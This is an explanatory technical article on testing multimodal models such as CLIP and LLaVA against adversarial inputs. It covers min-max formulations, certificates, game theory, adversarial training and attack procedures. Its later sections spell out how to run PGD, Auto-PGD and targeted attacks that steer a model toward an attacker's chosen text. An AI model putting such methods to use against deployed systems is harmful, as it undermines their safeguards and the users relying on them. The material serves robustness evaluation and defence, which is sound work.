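# Min-max testing of multimodal model robustness: attacks, defences and certificates

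## The worst-case question and the terms it needs

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. For models that take both images and text, researchers often ask which available defence leaves the least damage after an attacker makes the most harmful change the rules allow. This worst-case question is a min-max problem, because the defender minimises a quantity that the attacker maximises. It can't be solved exactly for large neural networks, so researchers rely on approximations, some of which are much better than others.

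### Multimodal models and adversarial examples

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as images, text or sound. Research on images and text mostly concerns two designs. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining, 2021) is a pair of encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. One encoder takes images, the other takes captions, and both place their embeddings in the same space. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that contrastive training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The trained model can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The user writes one caption per category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and the model picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

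The other design connects a vision encoder to a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports experiments on one such system, LLaVA. In LLaVA, an encoder processes the image, a small projection layer converts the result into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer to the user's question. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the general scheme as an encoder for each modality, a fusion step that combines the embeddings, and an output stage. Many encoders are reused from other projects, weaknesses included, and an error in one encoder passes into the fusion step.

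An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign a wrong label of their choice, and found such changes for every picture they tried on every network they studied. The changes were usually too slight to see, yet they caused one set of quite different photographs to all be classified as "ostrich". A model's tolerance of random noise is a poor guide to its behaviour under attack. When they added noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, the networks still classified about half correctly, but optimised changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correctly classified.

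### Threat model, perturbation set, budget and loss

A claim of robustness is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The perturbation set of an original input contains every altered version of it that the threat model allows. The budget, written ε, is the size limit on a change.

For images, the budget usually limits the change to each pixel value separately. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to four steps at once. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and its ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest entry. Malik and colleagues test at 4/255 and 8/255. Other norms suit other attackers. The ℓ0 norm, for example, counts how many values change, so it suits an attacker who may alter a few pixels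 by any amount. The ℓ∞ limit is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopt it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and leave fuller notions of visual similarity to later research.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and gradients (the gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value). A black-box attacker can only send queries, or build the attack on another model and hope it carries over. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture. Studies don't use these labels uniformly, so two black-box results are comparable only if their threat models match. Malik and colleagues, for example, use "black-box" for an attacker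 who knows the model's weights and gradients but not the random transformations that the user applies to the image beforehand, which many others would call grey-box.

The loss measures how bad the model's answer is. For a classifier, it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 2.3 if it is 10%. For a language model, the same quantity is added up over the words, or word fragments, of the correct answer. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss on the correct answer, while a targeted attacker picks a particular wrong output, such as a harmful text, and tries to lower the loss on that output. The perturbation set can be the same in both cases.

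### The min-max formula

With these terms the problem fits on one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\;\max_{(x',t')\in\mathcal{S}(x,t)} L(\theta;\,x',t',y)\;\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The original image is x, the original text is t and the correct answer is y. 𝒮(x,t) is the perturbation set for that image and text, and (x′,t′) is one altered pair from it. L is the loss of a model with weights θ on the altered pair. The "max" selects the altered pair in the set with the highest loss. This search is the inner maximisation, and carrying it out means attacking the model. The 𝔼 takes the average over inputs from the distribution 𝒟, in practice a collection of test or training examples. The "min" selects the weights that make this average of worst-case losses as small as possible, which is the outer minimisation. A defender who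 leaves the weights alone and chooses among other defences, such as compressing every image before it reaches the model, solves the same problem with a defence d in place of θ.

Because the "max" is inside the average, the attacker can design a separate change for each input. If the "max" were outside, the formula would describe a weaker attacker, who has to apply the same change to every input.

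Between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a walker values a sunny walk at 5 without an umbrella and 1 with one, and a rainy walk at −9 without and −5 with. The worst outcome is −9 without the umbrella and −5 with it, so a walker following the rule takes the umbrella, even though this lowers the value of a sunny walk from 5 to 1. The same rule is called min-max when outcomes are stated as losses instead of gains. Robust optimisation, a separate field since the 1970s, applies it to engineering, finance and other problems in which some quantity may lie anywhere within a known set.

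Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, already remarked that training on attacked images amounts to minimising the worst-case error. Mądry and colleagues studied the min-max problem itself, crediting Wald. Szegedy's group had looked for the smallest change that produces an error, whereas the min-max version fixes the size in advance and finds the change within that limit that increases the loss most. This lets researchers state a guarantee before anyone proposes a method. If the loss stays small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can fool the model, whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

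Two methods from this work are used throughout the field. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that changes an input in repeated small steps to raise the loss, moving the input back into the perturbation set whenever a step takes it outside. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs and generating new ones as the weights change. Neither method provides the guarantee by itself because, as Mądry and colleagues concede, one can never be certain that an attack has found the most harmful input.

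### What a second modality changes

Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can change a brightness value slightly, see how the loss changes, and repeat. Words can't be changed this gradually, because there are no intermediate values between "dog" and "cat". *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the text attacker's options as the set of sentences within a given number of character replacements, insertions or deletions of the original.

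Such a set is finite, so trying every member would give the exact maximum, but this is practical only when the budget is very small. A string of 50 letters has 1,250 variants with one letter replaced, and a computer can try them all. It has over 765,000 variants with two letters replaced, and the number keeps growing as the budget increases. For images, enumeration is infeasible even with a small budget, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each.

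The image and text budgets also have different units. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) sets a maximum change per pixel value for the image and a maximum number of word substitutions for the caption, and lets the attacker use both. Abad Rocamora and colleagues test with budgets of 2/255 for images and one character for text. Pixel changes and character changes can't be converted into a common unit, so a robustness figure for a multimodal model means little unless both budgets are reported with it.

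Errors are harder to define for text than for images. A change of 2/255 leaves a photograph of a dog recognisable, but changing one letter in a caption can turn one word into another, and a text-to-image model that then draws a different object is not making an error. Word substitutions are worse: Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which 56.5% of the attacks altered the meaning of the sentence. For this reason they use only character changes, and in their image-retrieval and image-generation tests they also forbid any change that creates a new English word. A text perturbation set without a rule of this kind will contain inputs whose correct answer has changed, so the maximum over it will overstate the model's weakness.

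Finally, the attacker may change both modalities at once. In *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the attack as one maximisation over all modalities together, each with its own budget. The joint perturbation set includes every image-only and text-only attack, because the attacker can always leave one modality unchanged, so the joint worst case is at least as bad as either separate one. It can be much worse, as Zhao and colleagues report that separate attacks on image and text often fail where a coordinated attack succeeds.

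### A case where the maximum is exact

If a model only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, we can calculate the worst attack without a search. Suppose such a model gives an image and a caption a score of 0.25, and its answer is correct whenever the score is positive. The image has three values, with weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 0.1 and may swap one word in the caption, which lowers the score by 0.20.

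Raising the loss here means lowering the score. The attacker does this best by shifting every image value by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so the two values with positive weights go down and the one with the negative weight goes up. These shifts lower the score by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a total of 0.10. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, for a linear score under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

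| What the attacker changes | Change in score | Score left | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 | correct |
| All three image values | −0.10 | 0.15 | correct |
| One word | −0.20 | 0.05 | correct |
| The second image value and one word | −0.23 | 0.02 | correct |
| All three image values and one word | −0.30 | −0.05 | wrong |

This model would pass if the image and the text were tested separately. A joint attack whose search happened to change only the second image value would leave a score of 0.02, and the tester would wrongly report that the model withstands joint attacks. The model has the same weakness in every row of the table, but only the last attack exposes it.

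The outer minimisation fits the same example. Imagine one defence that always undoes the word swap, another that always cancels the image changes, and resources for only one of them. The worst remaining score is 0.15 with the text defence and 0.05 with the image defence, so the min-max choice is the text defence. (Real defences are never this clean.)

The effect grows with the size of the input. If an image has 150,528 values and their weights average 0.001 in absolute size, a worst-case change of 4/255 per value, invisible to most viewers, moves the score by about 2.4. Random noise of the same size would move it far less, because its positive and negative effects on the score mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range in the worst direction raised its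 error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Three kinds of accuracy and the two-step procedure

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs a model still answers correctly under the attacks the testers ran. True robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under every allowed attack, and it is usually unknown. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that the model answers correctly under every allowed attack.

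A certificate is a mathematical proof that no member of the perturbation set makes the model's answer wrong on a given input. The linear model has a certificate here if the image budget shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04. Changes to the image can then lower the margin by at most 0.04 and the word swap can lower it by at most 0.20, so a margin of at least 0.01 remains and the answer stays correct under every allowed attack.

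Solving the min-max problem exactly is infeasible for large multimodal models, so Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) approximate it in two steps in *SoK*, a review of threats and defences. They replace the inner maximisation by running a chosen list of attacks, then replace the outer minimisation by comparing a chosen list of defences against those attacks.

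## What the mathematics says about the measured value

Running a list of attacks against a list of defences gives each defence a score, such as 55% accuracy under attack. That score is rarely the true worst case. We can work out mathematically whether it is too high or too low if we know what the researchers left out.

### One defence, bounded from two sides

For a fixed model and defence, every attack that obeys the threat model produces a member of the perturbation set. Running a list of attacks tests only a few of the set's many members, so the highest loss found can't exceed the highest loss in the whole set. An input is certainly vulnerable if any attack on the list produces a wrong answer, but if they all fail, it may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody ran. Accuracy under attack is therefore at or above true robust accuracy.

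A certificate errs in the opposite direction. Every input with a valid certificate is robust, but a robust input may lack one because the proof method is too crude. Together these facts give

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Suppose attacks break 45 of 100 inputs and a proof covers 30 of the other 55. The true robust accuracy then lies between 30% and 55%, and 25 inputs remain undecided. A better attack may lower the upper bound by breaking some of these, and a better proof may raise the lower bound by covering others.

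Testers get the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy by counting an input as broken if any attack on the list breaks it. If one attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs, another breaks 25, and 10 of these inputs are broken by both, the stronger attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but the two together break 45 inputs and leave 55%. A measured attack success rate is instead a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible attack.

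The argument requires only that each attack's output belong to the perturbation set, so it covers joint attacks on image and text as well as attacks on images alone. Both figures must refer to the same inputs and the same threat model, and an attack doesn't count if it exceeds its budget or changes the correct answer. The bounds apply only to the inputs tested. A figure of 55% measured on 100 inputs has a sampling error of roughly ten percentage points either way when applied to new inputs from the same source.

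The linear model from the first section shows how an input can end up undecided. Its score was 0.25, changes to the image could lower the score by 0.10, and swapping a word could lower it by 0.20. If the word swap can instead lower the score by only 0.10, the true worst score is 0.05, and the answer stays correct under every allowed attack. But if a proof method overestimates the drop from image changes as 0.20, its estimate of the total drop is 0.30. The lowest score it can guarantee is then −0.05, so it can't certify the input.

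At the original cost of 0.20, an incomplete search that changed one image value and one word left a score of 0.02, so it found no error. The same crude proof would also fail. A tester sees a failed attack and a failed proof in both cases, but the model is robust in only one.

### What short lists do to the comparison

Choosing among defences brings in the outer minimisation. Write L(d, a) for the average loss when defence d meets attack a, where a is a complete plan that assigns an altered version to every input. With D for all available defences and A for all allowed attacks, the value of the full problem is

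$$V=\min_{d\in D}\,\max_{a\in A}\,L(d,a)$$

Researchers work with shorter lists, D′ and A′. Removing attacks can only lower the worst loss recorded for each defence, so it lowers the value or leaves it unchanged. Removing defences takes options away from the defender, so it raises the value or leaves it unchanged. A table that is short on both sides contains both errors:

$$\min_{D}\max_{A'}L\;\le\;V\;\le\;\min_{D'}\max_{A}L$$

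$$\min_{D}\max_{A'}L\;\le\;\min_{D'}\max_{A'}L\;\le\;\min_{D'}\max_{A}L$$

The full value V and the table's value, which appears in the middle of the second line, lie in the same interval. Either may be larger, so a finite table gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on V.

In an invented example with two defences and two attacks, each entry is an attack success rate, and the defender wants the highest rate to be low.

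| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 25% | 30% | 30% |

If these are the only attacks and defences, the full value is 30% and the right choice is Q. Researchers who have only attack 1 will choose P and report 10%. Their ranking of the defences is wrong because the missing attack raises P's worst result far more than Q's. An attack that added the same amount to every defence's worst result would not change the ranking. Researchers who have both attacks but only defence P will report 60%, twice what they could achieve with Q. If they test P against only one attack, they will report 10% with attack 1 or 60% with attack 2.

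### Testing a claimed lower bound

Sun and colleagues treat the min-max problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, and they write that their deterministic version of it provides "a lower bound on defense performance". This would mean that the best defence does at least as well as the computed result, so the true damage is no greater than the computed damage.

The claim is correct under certain assumptions. If the defender picks from a short list of defences, and the inner maximum for each one covers every allowed attack, the computed damage is at least V. A defender who has more defences, or who may choose among them at random, can still use the best one from the short list, and an attacker who knows less than the game assumes can do no more damage. The review's formulation includes the crucial assumption, since Sun and colleagues give both sides full knowledge of the environment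 and of all available strategies.

Their experiments don't satisfy this condition because their two-step procedure runs only representative attacks. They acknowledge that defenders rarely know every strategy open to an attacker. With attacks missing, the measured accuracy of each tested defence is instead an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. For example, they report that JPEG compression plus a grammar checker raises retrieval accuracy from 6.6% to about 50% under a coordinated image-and-text attack. For the inputs they tested, that defence's true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50%, and the experiment gives no lower bound.

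"Performance" must also mean the same quantity throughout. When the defence is a detector, their formula adds a penalty for harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags, so a bound on the combined score isn't a bound on accuracy under attack. They describe the model-level results as a "conservative lower bound" for designing larger systems. That also requires that no safeguard added later makes an attack easier.

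### When the attacker has to move first

In the min-max problem the attacker moves second, after seeing the defence. Reversing the order gives the max-min problem, in which the attacker commits to an attack and the defender then picks the best reply. Moving second is never a disadvantage. To prove it, take any defence d₀ and any attack a₀:

$$\min_{d}L(d,a_0)\;\le\;L(d_0,a_0)\;\le\;\max_{a}L(d_0,a)$$

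This holds for every pair, so we may choose a₀ to make the left end as large as possible and d₀ to make the right end as small as possible:

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{d}\,L(d,a)\;\le\;\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\,L(d,a)$$

The two sides are equal when the game has a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Defence Q and attack 2 form a saddle point in the table above. The attacker does worse by switching to attack 1 against Q, and the defender does worse by switching to P against attack 2.

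Other tables have no saddle point. Imagine a defender who can protect either the image or the text.

| Defence | Image attack | Text attack | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image defence | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Text defence | 70% | 10% | 70% |

If the attacker moves second, the defender's best option is the image defence, at 60%. If the attacker moves first, the defender can match the defence to the attack, and the attacker gets at most 20%. An experimenter who fixes the attacks and then picks the defence that stops them is closer to the second situation, so the result will look better than the worst case.

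John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes for any finite table if both players may choose at random and we measure the expected loss. Game theorists call a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy, and a definite choice a pure one. Suppose the defender here uses the image defence with probability 0.6 and the text defence with probability 0.4. The image attack then succeeds in 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40% of cases, and the text attack in 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. An attacker who picks between the two attacks with equal probability also gets 40% against either defence, so neither side can improve. The attacker may know the defender's probabilities but must not learn which defence was drawn before choosing an attack, because that would restore the advantage of moving second.

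Mixing attacks helps an attacker only if the attacker commits before the defender. Against a fixed defence, a mixture does the weighted average of its attacks' damage, which can't exceed the damage from the strongest one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the same fact in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* to replace a maximum over all weightings of a finite list with a maximum over the list itself.

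*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies this theory to a chosen set of published attacks and defences. It puts them in a finite zero-sum table, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and finds the best probabilities by linear programming. The solution is exact for that table but may not hold against attacks left out of it. If the example also included a joint attack on image and text that succeeds 65% of the time against the image defence and 75% against the text defence, the defender would do best to use the image defence every time, which limits attack success to 65%. The 60/40 mixture, which limited attack success to 40% in the original example, would now allow 69%.

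### Randomised classifiers and equilibria

Real classifiers and perturbations come from infinite sets, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that one such game, for classifiers with two labels, has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In this game, the attacker may move every data point by a limited distance but incurs a small penalty, either for each point moved or for the distance moved.

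The proof follows the two players' best replies. Moving a point carries a penalty, so the attacker moves only points near enough to the decision boundary to change their label. These points leave the strip on their own side of the boundary, where the other class now dominates. The defender's best reply is to relabel that strip, which gives the attacker a reason to change its attack.

The result depends on the penalty. Pinot and colleagues give an example without it, using two bell-shaped distributions on a line, in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, the defender has no better boundary to move to, and a pure equilibrium exists. Their conclusion that no deterministic classifier can be optimally robust against every attack goes further than the theorem. Like the game in the theorem, the image-and-text table has no pure equilibrium, yet the image defence is still the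 best single choice by the min-max rule.

They also conclude that max-min is strictly below min-max in their game, so that an attack designed to work on any classifier is never as good as one tailored to the classifier in use. (Strictly, this also requires that best choices exist in both orders of play, because the two values can coincide without either player being able to reach them.)

A second theorem shows that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier has a lower worst-case error. The randomised classifier uses the deterministic one most of the time and occasionally a second classifier that is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first, with suitable probabilities. Pinot and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing in which 8 points are open to attack. Adversarial training reduces the number to 7. With a 50/50 mixture, 2 of the original attacks always succeed,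 while the other 6 and 3 new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

Pinot and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a budget of about 8/255. Under a version of PGD that took the mixture into account, the mixture had an expected accuracy of 55%, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training. The 55% is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack, and they acknowledge that the method provides no certified accuracy. Arithmetic suggests that the figure is too high. The mixture used its first, adversarially trained classifier 80% of the time. If that classifier is about as robust as the one tested separately, an attacker can target it alone and hold the mixture's accuracy to at most 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, even if the second classifier is always right. The attack that produced the 55%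 was therefore probably weaker than this one. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes optimal attacks.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) took up the open question of whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise. In its opening example, the data lies on a line. Half of it has the label −1 and is at position 0. The other half has the label +1 and is split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier assigns +1 only to points left of −0.5, and the other only to points right of 0.5. Each is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack. If the defender tosses a coin between them for each input, the attacker can still fool the system on every +1 point by moving it to 0. But moving a −1 point left or right fools only one of the two classifiers,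 so it works half the time. The worst-case error therefore falls from 1 to 3/4.

The mixture has this advantage when the defender must choose from a list of two classifiers. A classifier that always answers −1 has an error of 1/2 whatever the attacker does, which is lower than the mixture's error. The short list of defences therefore raises the value of the game, even in an example with only three positions.

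Their main result is general. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including the plain error count for networks with continuous activation functions, max-min equals min-max once both sides may randomise. The attacker has an optimal strategy. The defender may have none, but can come as close to the optimal value as desired, which is why the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria. Meunier and colleagues also prove that

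$$\text{max-min}\;\le\;\text{best randomised defence}\;\le\;\text{best deterministic defence}$$

where each term stands for a worst-case error. By their theorem the first two are equal, and a deterministic defender may have to accept more. An existence theorem of this kind supplies no number for any particular model, and the guarantee covers only a defender who can search all possible mixtures.

### Danskin's theorem and training on the attack found

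Adversarial training needs a rule for changing the weights when the quantity to reduce is itself a maximum. Write φ(θ) for the worst loss on one input over all changes δ in the perturbation set 𝒮. When the weights θ change, the most harmful δ may change too, so it isn't obvious that we can compute a gradient while holding δ fixed. John Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, settles this. If 𝒮 is closed and bounded, and the loss and its gradient in θ are continuous, then the slope of φ in any direction h is

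$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)}\,h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

where 𝒮*(θ) contains every change that attains the maximum loss. If there is only one such change, the gradient of the worst loss is simply the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change.

Mądry and colleagues used this to justify their method, which finds an attack with maximal loss, computes the gradient there, and steps against it. They stated that this step lowers the worst loss whenever the gradient isn't zero. PGD may not find the true maximum, so they added a weaker argument. If the attack it finds is the worst in some smaller region, the step lowers the worst loss for an attacker confined to that region. Even if it isn't, the step reduces the loss on that attacked input.

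*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the first statement. Even at an optimal attack, a step against the gradient can raise the worst loss, however small the step. This can happen when several attacks tie for worst, because Danskin's formula takes the maximum over all of them, while the training step uses only one.

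A gradient step that lowers the loss from one attack can raise the worst loss across attacks. In a model with two weights, u and v, let one attack give a loss of 1 + 2u + v and another a loss of 1 − 2u + v. At u = v = 0 both losses are 1. The gradient for the first attack is (2, 1), so a step of size 0.01 against it moves the weights to u = −0.02 and v = −0.01. The first loss falls to 0.95, but the second, now the worst, rises to 1.03. A step a hundred times smaller would still raise the worst loss, by a hundredth as much. The average of the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step of size 0.01 against it lowers both losses to 0.99.

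Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy based on such combinations, called Danskin's Descent Direction. The method collects several adversarial examples and searches for the weighting of their gradients that gives the steepest descent, as described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts it to language models. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training and training was more stable than with PGD. However, they also report that PGD training still gives better results for networks with two very common components, ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. The correction invalidates a proof that adversarial training must make progress, but adversarial training may still work well.

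Ties would be less worrying if the loss were convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the version of the theorem for this case, where the gradient at any one of the tied attacks is a valid subgradient. Subgradient methods with suitably shrinking steps reach the minimum of a convex function, even though single steps may increase its value. Neural-network losses aren't convex in their weights, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

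Another problem arises when the attack isn't optimal. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply if PGD fails to solve the inner problem, although adversarial training seems to work in practice against the type of perturbation used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) restates, from earlier work, a more general version of the theorem that covers networks whose loss has kinks, such as ReLU networks. This version still requires at least one truly optimal attack, and the paper gives an example where a non-optimal attack produces a zero gradient, so training stops before it has minimized the worst loss.

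### Different losses for attacker and defender

So far both players have used the same loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, the negative-logarithm loss from the first section. It replaces the error count, which jumps between 0 and 1 and so provides no useful gradient. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering the bound limits the error, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing any error.

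They give an example that can be illustrated with ten categories. One allowed change leads the model to give the correct category a probability of 11% and every other category at most 10%, so the answer is still correct, but the cross-entropy loss is about 2.2. Another change gives the correct category 49% and a wrong one 51%, so the answer is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first change, which is harmless. Accuracy under attack can therefore be higher than true robust accuracy even when the attack solves the usual inner maximisation perfectly.

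In Robey and colleagues' version, the attacker instead maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong category minus the score of the correct one. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong category and keeps the result with the largest margin. If the largest possible margin is positive, the change that produces it fools the model. They prove that if it isn't positive, no allowed change fools the model. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, on the inputs the attacker finds. The game is no longer zero-sum because the players optimise different quantities.

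The guarantee assumes that each search finds its true maximum, which gradient methods don't ensure for a deep network. On nine CIFAR-10 models with strong defences, the margin attack left accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above those left by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that ran for more iterations and with restarts. AutoAttack therefore gave a slightly tighter upper bound on robust accuracy for every model. One of its four attacks, a targeted one, matched or slightly beat the margin attack on all nine models when run alone for the same thirty iterations. The experiments support using the margin as an objective, but they don't show that existing attacks had missed much on these models.

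The method suits image classification with CLIP, because the wrong captions form a finite list and the attacker can target each in turn. A system like LLaVA can give a wrong answer in countless wordings, so an attacker would first have to choose which to target, and the proof would cover only those.

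## Attack experiments: how near they come to the true worst case

The gap between accuracy under attack and true robust accuracy depends on the attack's search method, the loss it optimizes, and the number of steps the tester has the compute to run.

### PGD step by step

For images under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD repeats one update:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal S}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta;\,x_k,y))\big)$$

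Here x_k is the image after k steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest image in the perturbation set 𝒮. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, use this update to attack CLIP. A run goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or add a random number between −ε and ε to each colour value.
2. Compute the loss on the current image and its gradient, which has one entry for each colour value.
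3. Raise a value by α if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
4. Project the result by cutting any total change larger than ε back to ε, and any value outside the valid brightness range back to the end of that range.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Take a colour value of 100, a budget of 4 and a step size of 3. If the gradient entry is positive twice in a row, the value goes to 103 and then to 106, which the projection reduces to 104. If the entry then turns negative, the next value is 101.

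On the linear model from the first section, PGD finds the exact worst change to the image because the gradient is the same everywhere. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04, each image value has moved by 0.04 after one step, 0.08 after two, and 0.10 after three, when projection reduces the total from 0.12. A neural network's gradient varies from place to place, so PGD may reach a point where the loss is higher than at nearby points but far below the maximum.

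Restarting an attack from new random points makes it less likely to miss an error. For example, suppose an attack can change a single colour value by anything from −4 to 4. The loss is lowest at +2 and rises towards both ends, but it is high enough for a wrong answer only at the +4 peak. Three times out of four, a run with small steps starts below +2, climbs towards −4 and misses the error. Five independent runs would all miss it with a probability of about 24%, and ten with about 6%.

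### Auto-PGD and ensembles of attacks

A poorly chosen step size can also weaken the attack. Large steps may jump back and forth over a peak, while small ones may never reach the edge of the perturbation set. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. The tester only has to choose the number of steps. The built-in settings don't suit every model, however. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) obtained a stronger attack on an image-captioning model by reducing the first step from 2ε to ε.

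A better step size can't help PGD if the loss gives no useful direction. When a classifier's scores are so far apart that the computer rounds the probability of the correct category to exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the correct category's score and the best wrong one by another gap between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so scaling up the scores doesn't make its gradient vanish.

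Croce and Hein's AutoAttack ensemble runs Auto-PGD with each of two losses. It adds FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs. They found that on some classifiers one of the four attacks fails badly, but at least one always works well. Attacks that leave similar accuracy may also fool the model on different images, so the ensemble gives a tighter bound than any single attack.

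### Signs that a search has failed

Testers can detect some failed searches without knowing the true maximum. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for robustness tests in 2019. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), they told testers to use several different attacks, including some designed around the defence, and to check that each attack had converged.

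Several checks on an attack follow from the definition of a maximum. A larger perturbation budget allows every image that a smaller one does, so the success rate of the best attack can't fall as the budget grows. Extra steps can't lower it either if the attack keeps its best result. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, so a search that still fails on many images must be faulty. A white-box attacker can do whatever a black-box attacker does, so if the black-box attack breaks more inputs, the white-box attack is probably following misleading gradients.

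These checks can reveal a bad search, but passing them doesn't prove that a search is good, because an attack that always stops at the same suboptimal local maximum could pass them all.

### Attacking a written answer

A captioning model produces a sentence, so the attacker needs a loss for a whole sequence of words. Schlarmann and Hein use

$$L=-\sum_{l=1}^{m}\log p\,(y_l\mid y_{<l},\,t,\,x+\delta)$$

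where y is a reference answer of m tokens (words or word fragments), y_l is its l-th token and y_{<l} stands for the tokens before it. The model also receives the text prompt t and the altered image x + δ. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, their product is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. At each position the attacker supplies the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written something else.

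In a targeted attack, y is the attacker's chosen text, and the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it. An untargeted attack can raise the loss without making the answer wrong, because an image can have many correct descriptions. For example, making "a red car" improbable may only lead the model to write "a maroon vehicle". Attacks that start from different reference answers may therefore succeed on different images.

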